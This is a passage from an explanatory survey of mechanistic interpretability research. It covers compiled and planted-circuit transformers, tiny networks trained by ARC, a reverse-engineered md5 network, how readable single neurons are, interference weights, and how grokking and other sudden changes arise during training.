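Researchers have also made transformers whose algorithm they know, since a chip is not a neural network. They write a program in RASP, a language whose basic operations match what attention heads and MLPs can do, and a compiler called Tracr turns the program into weights.

One such program calculates what fraction of the symbols so far are the letter x. For the input x, a, x, x, the outputs are 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75. An MLP in the first layer marks each x with a 1 and everything else with a 0, and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks up to the current position.

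Compiled weights look very different from trained ones. InterpBench, a test set from 2024, therefore uses each compiled network as a template for training a new one. Training rewards the new network for matching the program's behaviour under interchange interventions, and penalises any contribution from parts outside the planted circuit. The finished network has a known circuit, and its weights look more like those of an ordinary trained network.

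Circuit-finding methods score each connection in a network by how likely it is to belong to the circuit. A common measure of their success, edge AUROC, is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen true connection scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network on cases whose circuits were already known to recognise circuits in new ones. Its median AUROC on 16 unseen cases was 0.946, and a method they fitted to each case separately reached 0.950.

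These scores make the methods look more accurate than they are, because false connections usually far outnumber true ones. If a network has 5 true connections and 200 false ones, a score of 0.95 means that an average of 10 false connections outrank each true one. Methods that must output a definite circuit tend to miss true connections. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares three methods on 16 InterpBench cases and reports that 72% to 81% of their errors were missed connections.

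After finding a circuit, researchers still have to work out what each part does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave this task to AI agents in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, using 84 planted circuits with 163 parts in total. An agent observed a part, proposed a role for it, and wrote and ran code to test the proposal with interventions.

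The best agent picked the right label out of five for 79% of the parts, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 44%. The best result for describing the overall task was 83%. Descriptions of what individual parts do were much weaker, with a top average of 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 means "partially correct". An agent could therefore often identify the overall task without accurately describing the steps.

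Most failures came when the agents tested their ideas, for example because the test was incomplete or the code did not run. Khan and colleagues used models from early 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

It is hard to know how far these results carry over to ordinary transformers because, as Tan and colleagues note, there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for one. The planted programs are also short, and InterpBench trains its networks to respond cleanly to swaps, which probably makes them easier for methods that rely on swapping.

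### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead trains tiny networks in the ordinary way. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC believes it more or less understands one with 32 weights, but a serious attempt to understand one with 432 weights failed.

Both are recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and must give the position of the second-largest. With $d$ hidden units, the update rule is

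$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t),$$

and a final set of weights turns the last hidden state into a score for each position.

ARC has an unusual definition of an explanation: a mechanistic estimate of how well the network performs, deduced from the weights and not from trying examples. If the list has ten numbers, "10% accurate, because there are ten possible answers" is a mechanistic estimate, though a very poor one. ARC judges better estimates in two ways.

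The more practical test compares an estimate with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat, because running the 432-weight network on 10,000 random lists takes little computation and typically gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

The stricter test is surprise accounting, which measures how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. Each check the explanation depends on adds one bit of surprise if it could equally well have gone either way. If the explanation depends on two numbers agreeing to within one part in 2,048, that adds 11 bits, because 2,048 is 2¹¹. The total also includes any surprise about the network's accuracy that remains after the explanation.

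ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no more than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. For example, picking the best of 1,024 random networks takes 10 bits. The idea is that training can produce only a limited number of coincidences. If an explanation relies on more than that, some of them probably have a common cause that the explanation leaves out.

The smallest example has two hidden units and ten weights. It takes two numbers as input, so the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that always gets this right. Its two units end up holding $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$. For the inputs 3 and 5, these are 2 and 0, so the network picks the first position. Swapping the inputs swaps these values, and the network picks the second position.

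In the trained network, the difference between the two scores is always $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, but the positive numbers $a_0$ and $a_1$ change between six regions of inputs. In four regions, the answer is right as long as the correct one of $a_0$ and $a_1$ is larger. The other two regions include inputs where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are almost equal, so $a_0$ and $a_1$ must nearly match there. They agree to within about one part in 2,048, which gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

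ARC adds up the surprise as follows:

- 14 bits for checking the signs of the ten weights and whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size;
- 4 bits for checking which number is larger in four of the regions;
- 22 bits for the two close matches.

The total is about 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation involved, since training probably had to make the numbers match for the network to be so accurate.

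| Hidden units | Length of list | Weights | Accuracy | Accuracy of a hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | over 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 hidden units) |

The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so checking every region is impractical for deeper networks. For the 32-weight network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries between its parts. This method was about as efficient as sampling, but ARC is less sure that it counts as full understanding.

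In the 432-weight network, the researchers found meaningful quantities in the hidden state. At each step, unit 2 is set to the sum of the old values of units 2 and 4, and unit 4 is set to the amount by which the new input exceeds that sum. If the inputs are 3, 7 and 5, unit 2 holds 0, 3 and 7, while unit 4 holds 3, 4 and 0. The two units always add up to the largest input so far, or to zero if every input so far has been negative.

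Three more units build on this pair, and two of them track what the maximum would be without one of the recent inputs. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

That accounts for five of the 16 units. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections and are hard to describe this way. ARC built a network by hand that uses the same idea throughout, but could not match most of the trained network's units to it. The descriptions of the five units are also approximate, and nobody has worked out how the errors add up. So the researchers know part of what the network does, but cannot deduce from this that it is right 95.3% of the time. ARC has set this as an open challenge, and would regard matching random sampling on such a network as a major breakthrough.

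This standard resembles using short proofs to judge explanations of permutation networks, except that an estimate needs no guarantee. It is stricter than most researchers would require, because someone could know an algorithm's main steps without being able to calculate how often it fails. An accurate estimate could also come from a calculation that no person can follow, and ARC accepts that its approach is "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but "perhaps not" interpretability.

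Still, I think the failure is informative, because the task is easy to state and researchers can measure everything in the network. Finding a few clear quantities inside it did not lead to an explanation of how the whole network works.

### A hash function in the form of a network

The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle that required this kind of complete account. Solvers received all the weights of a network that takes text and outputs 0 for almost any input, and they had to find out what the network was for. The firm's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?* describes how a university student called Alex solved the puzzle.

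All the weights were whole numbers, so Alex realised that someone had designed the network by hand. The last two layers were fairly easy to read. For each of 16 numbers $v$ from the previous layers, they calculated

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v-x-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v-x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(v-x+1),$$

which is 1 if $v$ equals a stored number $x$ and 0 if it is any other whole number. The final output was positive only if all 16 matched. The remaining question was what the other layers, about 2,500 in all, did to the text.

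Alex first tried to trace the connections by hand, and then to have a computer solve the whole network as a set of equations. Many units only passed a number along, so he merged them, reducing the problem from about 2 million units to 75,000. The solver still never finished. A different type of solver reduced the problem to 20,000 yes-or-no variables and then made no further progress.

Alex made the breakthrough by reasoning that a designer who wanted a solvable puzzle that defeats brute force might have used a hash function, which turns a text into a short code and is hard to run backwards. The layer widths also repeated the same pattern 32 times. With help from ChatGPT, he listed common hash functions, ran them on test inputs, and found that md5 gave the same 16 numbers as the network.

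So far he had identified only the function the network computed. The network gave wrong codes for texts longer than 32 characters, and to find out why, he matched its units to the variables in the standard md5 procedure. He traced the fault to the first seven layers, which stored the text's length incorrectly. Jane Street had not known about this bug. His explanation is about as good as one could hope for, because it matches the intermediate steps and accounts for an unexpected failure.

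It did not immediately give Alex the answer, because knowing how md5 works does not make it reversible. He finally found the hidden text, two English words separated by a space, by trying combinations from a longer word list than he had used before.

Alex's success supports Jonas and Kording's point about hypotheses. He spent days simplifying the network without recognising its algorithm, but confirmed the right idea quickly once he had it. However, md5 was already in textbooks, whereas a trained network may use a procedure that nobody has written down, and its weights will not be whole numbers.

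### How readable single neurons are

Several studies from 2026 report encouraging results about neurons in large language models, where "neurons" means the units inside a model's MLPs.

Researchers had largely given up on reading neurons one at a time, because many seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Many researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate a network's activations into cleaner "features".

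*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. In a project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons had counted as interpretable.

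On this view, much of what looks like arbitrary mixing is a neuron's job expanding during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata stresses that the 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct tests. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model at every step raised its loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a removed neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage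 from removing it. Some neurons remained truly polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and to text about who wrote the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the name "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

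Readable neurons could make circuits easier to find. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons describe circuits as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, so the autoencoders may be unnecessary.

The number of neurons involved is still a difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

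A network's algorithm depends on how its parts combine and in what order, so a list of what each neuron does is not enough to recover it. Engineers know exactly how each transistor in the 6502 behaves, and most units in Jane Street's network did something trivial, but neither fact explains what the whole system computes. Descriptions that recover most of a neuron's effect also leave some error, which may build up when researchers replace thousands of neurons at once. The 2026 findings make it more plausible that researchers can recover algorithms from large models, because they can start with neurons whose functions have been described, but they still have to work out the connections.

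### Weights that look functional but are not

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) identifies a central obstacle to finding connections the obvious way, by reading them from the weights. Some connections, called interference weights, are a side effect of squeezing many signals through the narrow residual stream. A large weight between two readable parts therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the first affects the second in a useful way.

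In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such weights in a one-layer transformer they trained at Anthropic. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, but its residual stream has only 256 numbers per position. The model therefore can't set the connection between every pair of tokens independently, and strengthening one changes others.

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which the model must predict "E" after the token "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Someone who read only the weights would therefore attribute to the model a rule that is never useful on that data.

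The model still gets the word right because other contributions outweigh this one. Its prediction is the sum of three paths: one directly from the current token, one through attention and one through the MLP. Each path alone favours a wrong continuation (" Mrs", "ely" and "ATION"), but all three give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total.

Turner and colleagues sorted the connections by effectiveness, which is how much a connection changes the model's predictions, and helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when they remove it. A connection can be large but ineffective if other paths always outweigh it, as with "utions". The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, but those of middling effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful.

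Removing the ineffective connections still left a complicated model. Its 2.9 million weights become about 331 million connections when written out as direct links between tokens, positions, MLP features and outputs. Turner and colleagues could delete the least effective 70% of these with almost no increase in loss, and 85% with a small increase. When they kept only 1%, which is about as many connections as the original model has weights, the model performed much worse. In a random sample, nearly half of the connections helped at least slightly on average. Even counting only those with a statistically significant benefit leaves tens of millions to explain in this single-layer model.

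Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference is "necessary but not sufficient" for reading a model's circuits from its weights. Some of the remaining complexity may come from the MLP features they used, a few of which were polysemantic. Those features cannot explain the "utions" connection, because it runs directly from one token to another. They suspect that they could describe the same model with far fewer connections by using different units, such as tokens grouped by language or part of speech, but they have not yet found units that work.

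## What a sudden internal change can indicate

Two of the networks described above improved abruptly. The modular-addition transformer went from failing on unseen pairs to answering nearly all of them, and the parity network's loss on long sequences dropped when its hidden states merged. In both cases, researchers had examined the network's internals and found one procedure replacing another. A sudden change alone is much weaker evidence of such a replacement. A network can also improve suddenly while it steadily strengthens a single mechanism, and its internals can reorganise after it has already learned the task.

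What counts as a jump also depends on the measurement. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets* (Jithendrakumar, 2026) tracked how well image classifiers separated the classes internally across 75 training runs. It counted a "phase transition" whenever this measure changed by more than 5% of its starting value between one check and the next. Training lasted 50 epochs with a check every five, so a run could have at most about ten transitions. The two larger designs averaged around eight, which means most of their training counted as a transition. Runs with more transitions had lower accuracy on two of the four benchmarks, but this mostly reflected differences between the designs. Once Jithendrakumar treated each design as a separate category, no significant link remained.

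### Smooth growth that looks abrupt

The simplest network with a plateau has two weights in a row and no non-linear units. It multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, so all that matters for the output is the product $a = w_1w_2$. If the correct multiplier is $s$, gradient descent changes each weight at a rate that depends on the other:

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2(s-a), \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1(s-a).$$

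If the two weights start out equal, these combine into

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a).$$

Growth is slow at first because $a$ is small, and slow at the end because $s-a$ is small. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this equation for linear networks and solved it. Going from strength $a_0$ to strength $a_1$ takes

$$t = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{a_1(s-a_0)}{a_0(s-a_1)}.$$

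With $s = 1$, a network that starts at 0.001 reaches half strength at time 3.5, and one that starts at 0.000001 reaches it at time 6.9. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.2 units of time in both. A smaller starting value lengthens the plateau without making the rise faster, although the rise looks steeper on a plot that covers twice the time.

The weights follow the same rule before, during and after the jump. During the plateau, $a$ doubles about every 0.35 units of time, so its growth would be visible from the start on a logarithmic scale.

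The plateau also depends on the starting weights. If one weight starts at 1 and the other at 0, the product grows fastest at the beginning and reaches half strength at time 0.6. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) gives an exact solution for larger linear networks in which the S-shaped curve and a plain exponential approach are both limiting cases. Two networks can therefore end up doing the same multiplication even if only one of them went through a sudden jump.

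A larger linear network has many such strengths, one for each link between a pattern in the inputs and a pattern in the outputs. The time needed to learn a link is roughly proportional to $1/s$, so the network learns strong links first. Suppose there are two links, with $s = 3$ and $s = 1$, and both start at 0.001. The first reaches half strength at time 1.3 and the second at 3.5. The loss, taken as half the sum of the squared gaps, starts at about 5, levels off a little below 0.5 and then falls to zero.

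During the pause, the weights are near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat but still slopes down in some direction. Saddles here are settings of the weights, rather than hidden states as in the recurrent networks. In these linear networks, every resting point other than the best solutions is a saddle, so training can stall for a long time but doesn't get stuck permanently. Researchers call the resulting staircase saddle-to-saddle learning and have proved that some simple non-linear networks learn this way too.

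The exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs and starting weights arranged so that the links do not interfere with each other. In simulations that started from small random weights, Saxe and colleagues found curves close to the predicted ones, even in a network with tanh units, though they warn that this probably depends on the task. Each step of the staircase adds a component to what the network computes without replacing the procedure it was already using.

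### One solution overtaking another

Grokking is harder to explain as simple growth, because the network already fits its training examples before it improves on new ones. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah et al., 2023) proposes that the network keeps changing because a more efficient mechanism is available, meaning one that produces equally high scores from smaller weights. The usual classification loss keeps falling as the score of the right answer rises further above the others, so minimising it pushes the weights up, while weight decay pushes them down. The balance between these two pressures favours the more efficient mechanism.

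On this account, grokking requires two mechanisms that fit the training examples, one that memorises them and a general one that is more efficient but slower to learn. The network memorises first, and then the general mechanism gradually takes over.

Varma and colleagues tested whether these conditions are sufficient in a toy simulation. Two fixed lookup tables represented the two mechanisms, and gradient descent adjusted only how strongly each one contributed. Each strength was a product of two numbers, as in the linear network, so it grew slowly from a small starting value. The simulation reproduced the delayed improvement. Performance on unseen cases never improved when they made the general table less efficient than the memorising one, and the delay disappeared when gradient descent learned both strengths equally fast.

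A memorising mechanism needs larger weights for every example it has to store, while a general one handles extra examples without changing. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues derived four predictions from this and tested them on one-layer transformers that add modulo 113:

- Networks trained on random answers, which they can only memorise, should need larger weights for the same scores as the dataset grows, while general networks should not. The experiments confirmed this, with a lot of variation between seeds.
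- A network that has already grokked should lose its ability if training continues on a small enough part of its data. This "ungrokking" occurred, with a sharp boundary between dataset sizes that preserved accuracy and sizes that destroyed it.
- Accuracy after ungrokking should not depend on the strength of weight decay, because the critical size doesn't. The curves for different strengths almost coincided.
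- Close to the critical size, a network might settle on a mixture and reach only middling accuracy on unseen pairs. Of 200 runs, at least six clearly did.

The last prediction is the weakest, since the theory allows such "semi-grokking" but does not require it. Ungrokking is the most informative result. Further training on the reduced set removed the general mechanism, even though the set contained no new examples and the mechanism still answered every remaining one correctly. A mechanism that simply grows to full strength, as in the linear network, would not weaken again.

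Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is incomplete, because networks sometimes grok without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent has other, weaker tendencies that favour efficient solutions. They also do not explain why the general mechanism is slower to learn.

### Trading fit against complexity

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a more general account of how one solution can displace another. It concerns Bayesian learning, which does not follow a single network through training. Instead, it assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, given $n$ training examples. The probability of a whole region of settings depends on a quantity called the free energy, roughly

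$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n,$$

where lower is better. $L$ is the loss per example at the best point in the region, and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the weights have to be set.

To define $\lambda$, take all the weight settings near a solution that have a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the solution's loss. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume they occupy shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^\lambda$. If the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, these settings form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$, they form a strip of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = \tfrac12$. In simple cases like these, $\lambda$ is half the number of directions in which moving the weights raises the loss. A low $\lambda$ means that many settings work almost equally well.

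*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) applied the formula to a network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Only one input is active at a time. The network gives each stored input a direction in the plane, and good solutions arrange these directions as regular polygons. A pentagon stores five inputs and ignores the sixth, with a mean squared error of 0.0687 and $\lambda = 7$. A hexagon stores all six, with an error of 0.0482 and $\lambda = 8.5$. The hexagon has to fix three more numbers (the sixth input's two coordinates and an offset), and each adds a half to $\lambda$.

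In this model, $L$ is half the mean squared error, so the free energies are as follows:

| Training examples | Pentagon | Hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35.7 | 41.6 |
| 1,000 | 82.7 | 82.8 |
| 10,000 | 408.2 | 319.2 |

The two shapes have equal free energy at about 1,010 examples. A shape's probability falls exponentially as its free energy rises, so the change is abrupt. The shapes are about equally likely at 1,000 examples, but at 2,000 the odds favour the hexagon by more than 9,000 to 1. The calculation leaves out smaller terms that could shift the crossover considerably. Chen and colleagues confirmed by random sampling that the main transition predicted by the theory occurs.

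Ordinary training is different because the network moves through one setting after another while the amount of data stays fixed. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model with gradient descent, it also passed through polygons, and each drop in the loss came with a jump in the estimated $\lambda$. They hypothesise that a Bayesian transition underlies every sudden change in training. In grokking, where both solutions already fit the training data, the formula would favour the one with the smaller $\lambda$.

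A jump in $\lambda$ shows that the weights have become more or less constrained, but not what the network now computes. One variant of the pentagon always outputs 1/12, the average value, for the sixth input. It has $\lambda = 8.5$, the same as the hexagon, though it stores nothing about the sixth input.

### A reorganisation that follows learning

When a modular-addition network groks, its weight matrices also become simpler. A weight matrix acts more strongly along some separate directions than others, and its effective rank is a rough count of the directions it uses. Three directions of equal strength give an effective rank of 3, while strengths of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.9. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that this simplification may drive grokking. On this reading, the network memorises first, and weight decay then pushes it to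 generalise by favouring low-rank matrices.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 97. The 29 that grokked had all memorised the training pairs by step 250, but reached 95% accuracy on unseen pairs anywhere between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The effective rank of the weights leading into the MLP fell most steeply about 900 steps after a network reached 95%, however late that was. It fell by about 60% in these networks, and by 15–23% in seven that memorised without ever grokking.

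Timing alone can't show whether the fall in rank caused the improvement in accuracy or the reverse, because the two overlapped. Accuracy of 95% is close to the end of the improvement, and the fall in rank began about 1,900 steps earlier, when accuracy averaged 34%.

Their interventions are better evidence. Mehendale and Chopra limited the number of directions a matrix could use by writing it as a product of two narrower matrices. Writing a matrix as a product changes how the network learns even when the product can still have full rank, so the proper control is a product of two matrices wide enough not to limit its rank.

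| Directions allowed | MLP input weights: runs that grokked | Mean step | Embedding: runs that grokked | Mean step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | – |

The finished networks need only about 13 directions in the MLP's input weights and 8 in the embedding, the matrix that turns each number into a point. Most of the limits therefore allowed enough directions for the final solution, but they still tended to delay grokking or prevent it. The averages include only the runs that succeeded, which makes the limits look less harmful than they were. With five runs per setting, the data are also very noisy, as the odd result for 24 directions in the embedding suggests.

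In a separate experiment on a simple MLP, the control showed that limiting the first layer to 32 directions slowed learning. The unmodified network grokked at about step 12,500. Writing the first layer as a product, with no limit, sped this up to about step 1,700. Adding the limit to the product form delayed grokking to about step 4,100. Without the control, the limited network's lead over the unmodified one would have looked like strong support for the idea that low rank causes grokking.

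These experiments show that imposing low rank from the start does not make grokking happen earlier. They leave open whether a network needs extra directions while it is learning a solution and benefits from losing them later.

Some apparent changes in the MLP came from the choice of measure. After it grokked, its solution seemed more compact because the number of directions needed to preserve its accuracy fell from about 110 to 65 out of 128. But the number needed to keep its outputs within 10% of their original values stayed at about 122. The gap between its scores for right and wrong answers had widened, so Mehendale and Chopra could remove more directions before any answer changed. In the transformer, the number needed to stay within 10% did fall, from 27–53 directions per matrix to 8–13.

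Effective rank in the MLP barely changed while the network grokked, and began to fall only thousands of steps later. This late fall came from how the optimiser updates the weights. The optimiser divides each update by the recent size of the gradient plus a tiny constant, so once the gradients are smaller than the constant, the constant sets the step size. When Mehendale and Chopra made the constant 100 times larger, effective rank rose slightly instead of falling.

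They also tested whether the degree to which the weights follow regular waves could give early warning of grokking. This measure rose before nearly every transformer grokked, but it also rose in every network that never grokked.

### What builds up during a plateau

A network can make a lot of internal progress while its loss stays flat. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on fresh examples at every step, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorise. In the main task, the network reads 16 numbers, copies the first, and then gives the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For an input that begins 5, 9, 14, the output begins 5, 14, 6.

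During the plateau, the network learned to copy the first number but got most of the rest wrong. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its outputs were the same as the next one. The hidden states at different positions also became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means identical directions. Both the repetition and the similarity between hidden states had begun to fade before the loss dropped.

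The share of attention on the numbers needed for each sum rose slowly during training, from near 0 to about 0.8, and part of this rise came during the plateau, when the loss was barely moving. Gopalani and Hu then changed the attention on those numbers during training. Multiplying it by 10 shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it.

They also copied parts of a finished network into a new one before training. With the finished attention pattern in place, the rest of the network learned quickly and without a noticeable plateau. The finished MLP did not help in this way, and neither did the finished embeddings. This is good evidence that learning where to attend was the bottleneck, though they do not know why it is so slow. (An attention score depends on a product of learned matrices, so it may start slowly for the same reason as the product of two weights.)

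Language models go through a similar early stage. Within a few steps of training, hidden states in Pythia models became nearly parallel, and many outputs repeated a single token. In the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model, the average similarity between hidden states fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden progress before grokking. They separated each network's final layer, called the readout, from the earlier layers, which produce the representation. An earlier theory held that the representation hardly changes until grokking begins. To test this, they measured how many random directions are enough to keep the representations of different answers separable by flat boundaries. The fewer directions needed, the easier the answers are to tell apart.

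The number fell gradually in networks trained on modular addition, permutations and a version of parity. On training inputs, between 20% and 80% of the total fall came before accuracy on unseen inputs began to rise. On unseen inputs, between 5% and 50% of the fall came before that point, so in some of these networks most of the improvement came late.

Before grokking, updates to the readout based on the network's representation fitted training examples much better than unseen ones. This gap faded as the network grokked, and it was much smaller in comparison networks that generalised without a delay. The jump in accuracy may therefore come from a representation that improves steadily until the readout can use it on new inputs.

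Chou and colleagues also re-examined a well-known report of grokking on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The original researchers had multiplied the starting weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. With these settings, a probe trained on the representation became less accurate early in training, which means the representation was getting worse. The later improvement was partly a recovery from this damage, and accuracy on unseen images still ended at only about 80%. When the network was trained with ordinary starting weights and the full dataset, there was no longer a delay between fitting the training images and generalizing to unseen ones.

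### Pruning long after the network generalises

A mechanism can also change greatly without affecting performance. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) studied a graph network, which stores numbers at each point of a map-like graph and updates them using the point's neighbours. Its task was to find the shortest distance from a starting point to every point within two steps.

The standard method is the Bellman-Ford algorithm. At each step, it updates every point by adding each neighbour's recorded distance to the length of the connection and keeping the smallest total. If one neighbour is 3 from the start and 4 from the point, and another is 5 from the start and 1 from the point, the totals are 7 and 6, so the new distance is 6.

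The network was trained on graphs with at most six points and tested on graphs with up to 200. Training penalised the total size of the weights in a way that drives unneeded weights to zero. By epoch 1,000, the network did well on the large graphs. In the finished network, a circuit with 10 of the 18,240 connections did the task by itself slightly more accurately than the whole network, and removing the circuit destroyed performance.

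He, Jenne and colleagues tested those 10 connections alone at earlier checkpoints and found that they did not work until about epoch 3,000. At epoch 1,000, the network relied on a much larger circuit, which the penalty then trimmed. The circuit needed the extra connections at that stage, so they were not leftovers of memorised answers. In another version of the experiment, the smallest circuit did not appear until around epoch 18,000.

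Measuring progress by testing the final mechanism at earlier checkpoints can be misleading. Here, it would have placed the start of generalisation about 2,000 epochs too late. It is also unclear whether the larger circuit already used the Bellman-Ford steps. If it did, the later change affected only how many parts of the network carried them out.

### Evidence for a new algorithm

A network can change its algorithm without any jump in performance. Suppose researchers repeat the earlier test at two checkpoints, changing an internal 92 to 93 as the network computes 23 × 14. If the answer becomes 323 at the first checkpoint and 325 at the second, the network has switched from long multiplication to doubling, though its loss could be the same at both.

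The most direct evidence is therefore an intervention whose effects differ before and after the change as they would if the network had switched from one specific algorithm to another. Researchers also have to rule out simpler explanations. If a mechanism has only become stronger, amplifying it at the earlier checkpoint should produce the later behaviour. In the linear network, multiplying the output would do this at any point on the plateau. If only the speed of learning has changed, a run with a different learning rate should pass through the same internal stages at different times.

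A network may also have changed only how it encodes the same quantities. Mehendale and Chopra applied the readout of one MLP to the representation of another, trained from a different seed, and it gave the right answer 1% of the time. After they rotated the representation to match, accuracy rose to 96%, so the two networks held the same information in different orientations. The rotation did not help with untrained networks or with networks trained on multiplication. The same test could compare two checkpoints of one network. Success would suggest a change of encoding, but failure would be harder to interpret, because the earlier representation might be less developed.

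A network's mistakes provide further evidence if they change in type as well as frequency. A network that has memorised its training pairs fails on pairs it has not seen, while one that uses the Pizza algorithm with a single circle fails on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite each other on that circle.

Knowing both candidate algorithms in detail helps to tell which one a network uses. He, Jenne and colleagues trained a second graph network to report distances and whether each point could be reached. The textbook method for the second task spreads a "reached" mark from point to point. The network instead multiplied its internal value for the distance by −0.29 and added 2.65, so a large distance counted as unreachable. This shortcut couldn't be detected from the network's test answers about reachability, which were all correct. Raising the internal distance should change this network's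 answer about reachability but would have no effect on a network that spreads marks.

Of the grokking cases, the modular-addition transformer comes closest to meeting this standard, because deleting its five key frequencies did little harm early in training and serious harm later. Most of that change came before the sudden improvement.

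## Transformers followed through training

A language model learns many things at once, and its loss averages over all of them, so a single new mechanism is rarely visible in the loss curve. The best-known exception occurs early in training, when transformers with at least two layers form attention heads that continue repeated patterns. Researchers have studied this change more closely than any other in language models, but they disagree about how typical it is.

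### Induction heads

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, A, and raises the probability that the token that followed it, B, comes next. For example, if a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again, the head raises the probability of "Dursley". Researchers write this rule as A B … A → B. It works for any A and B, including pairs that never appeared together in training.

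It takes two heads in different layers. If each word is one token, they work as follows:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position. The position of "Dursley" then also contains the information that "Mrs" came before it.
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head computes a query that matches positions whose previous token was "Mrs". It therefore attends to "Dursley".
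3. The induction head copies "Dursley" into the prediction.

An ordinary one-layer model can't do this, because its attention heads compare only the two tokens themselves, and "Dursley" contains no information about the word before it.

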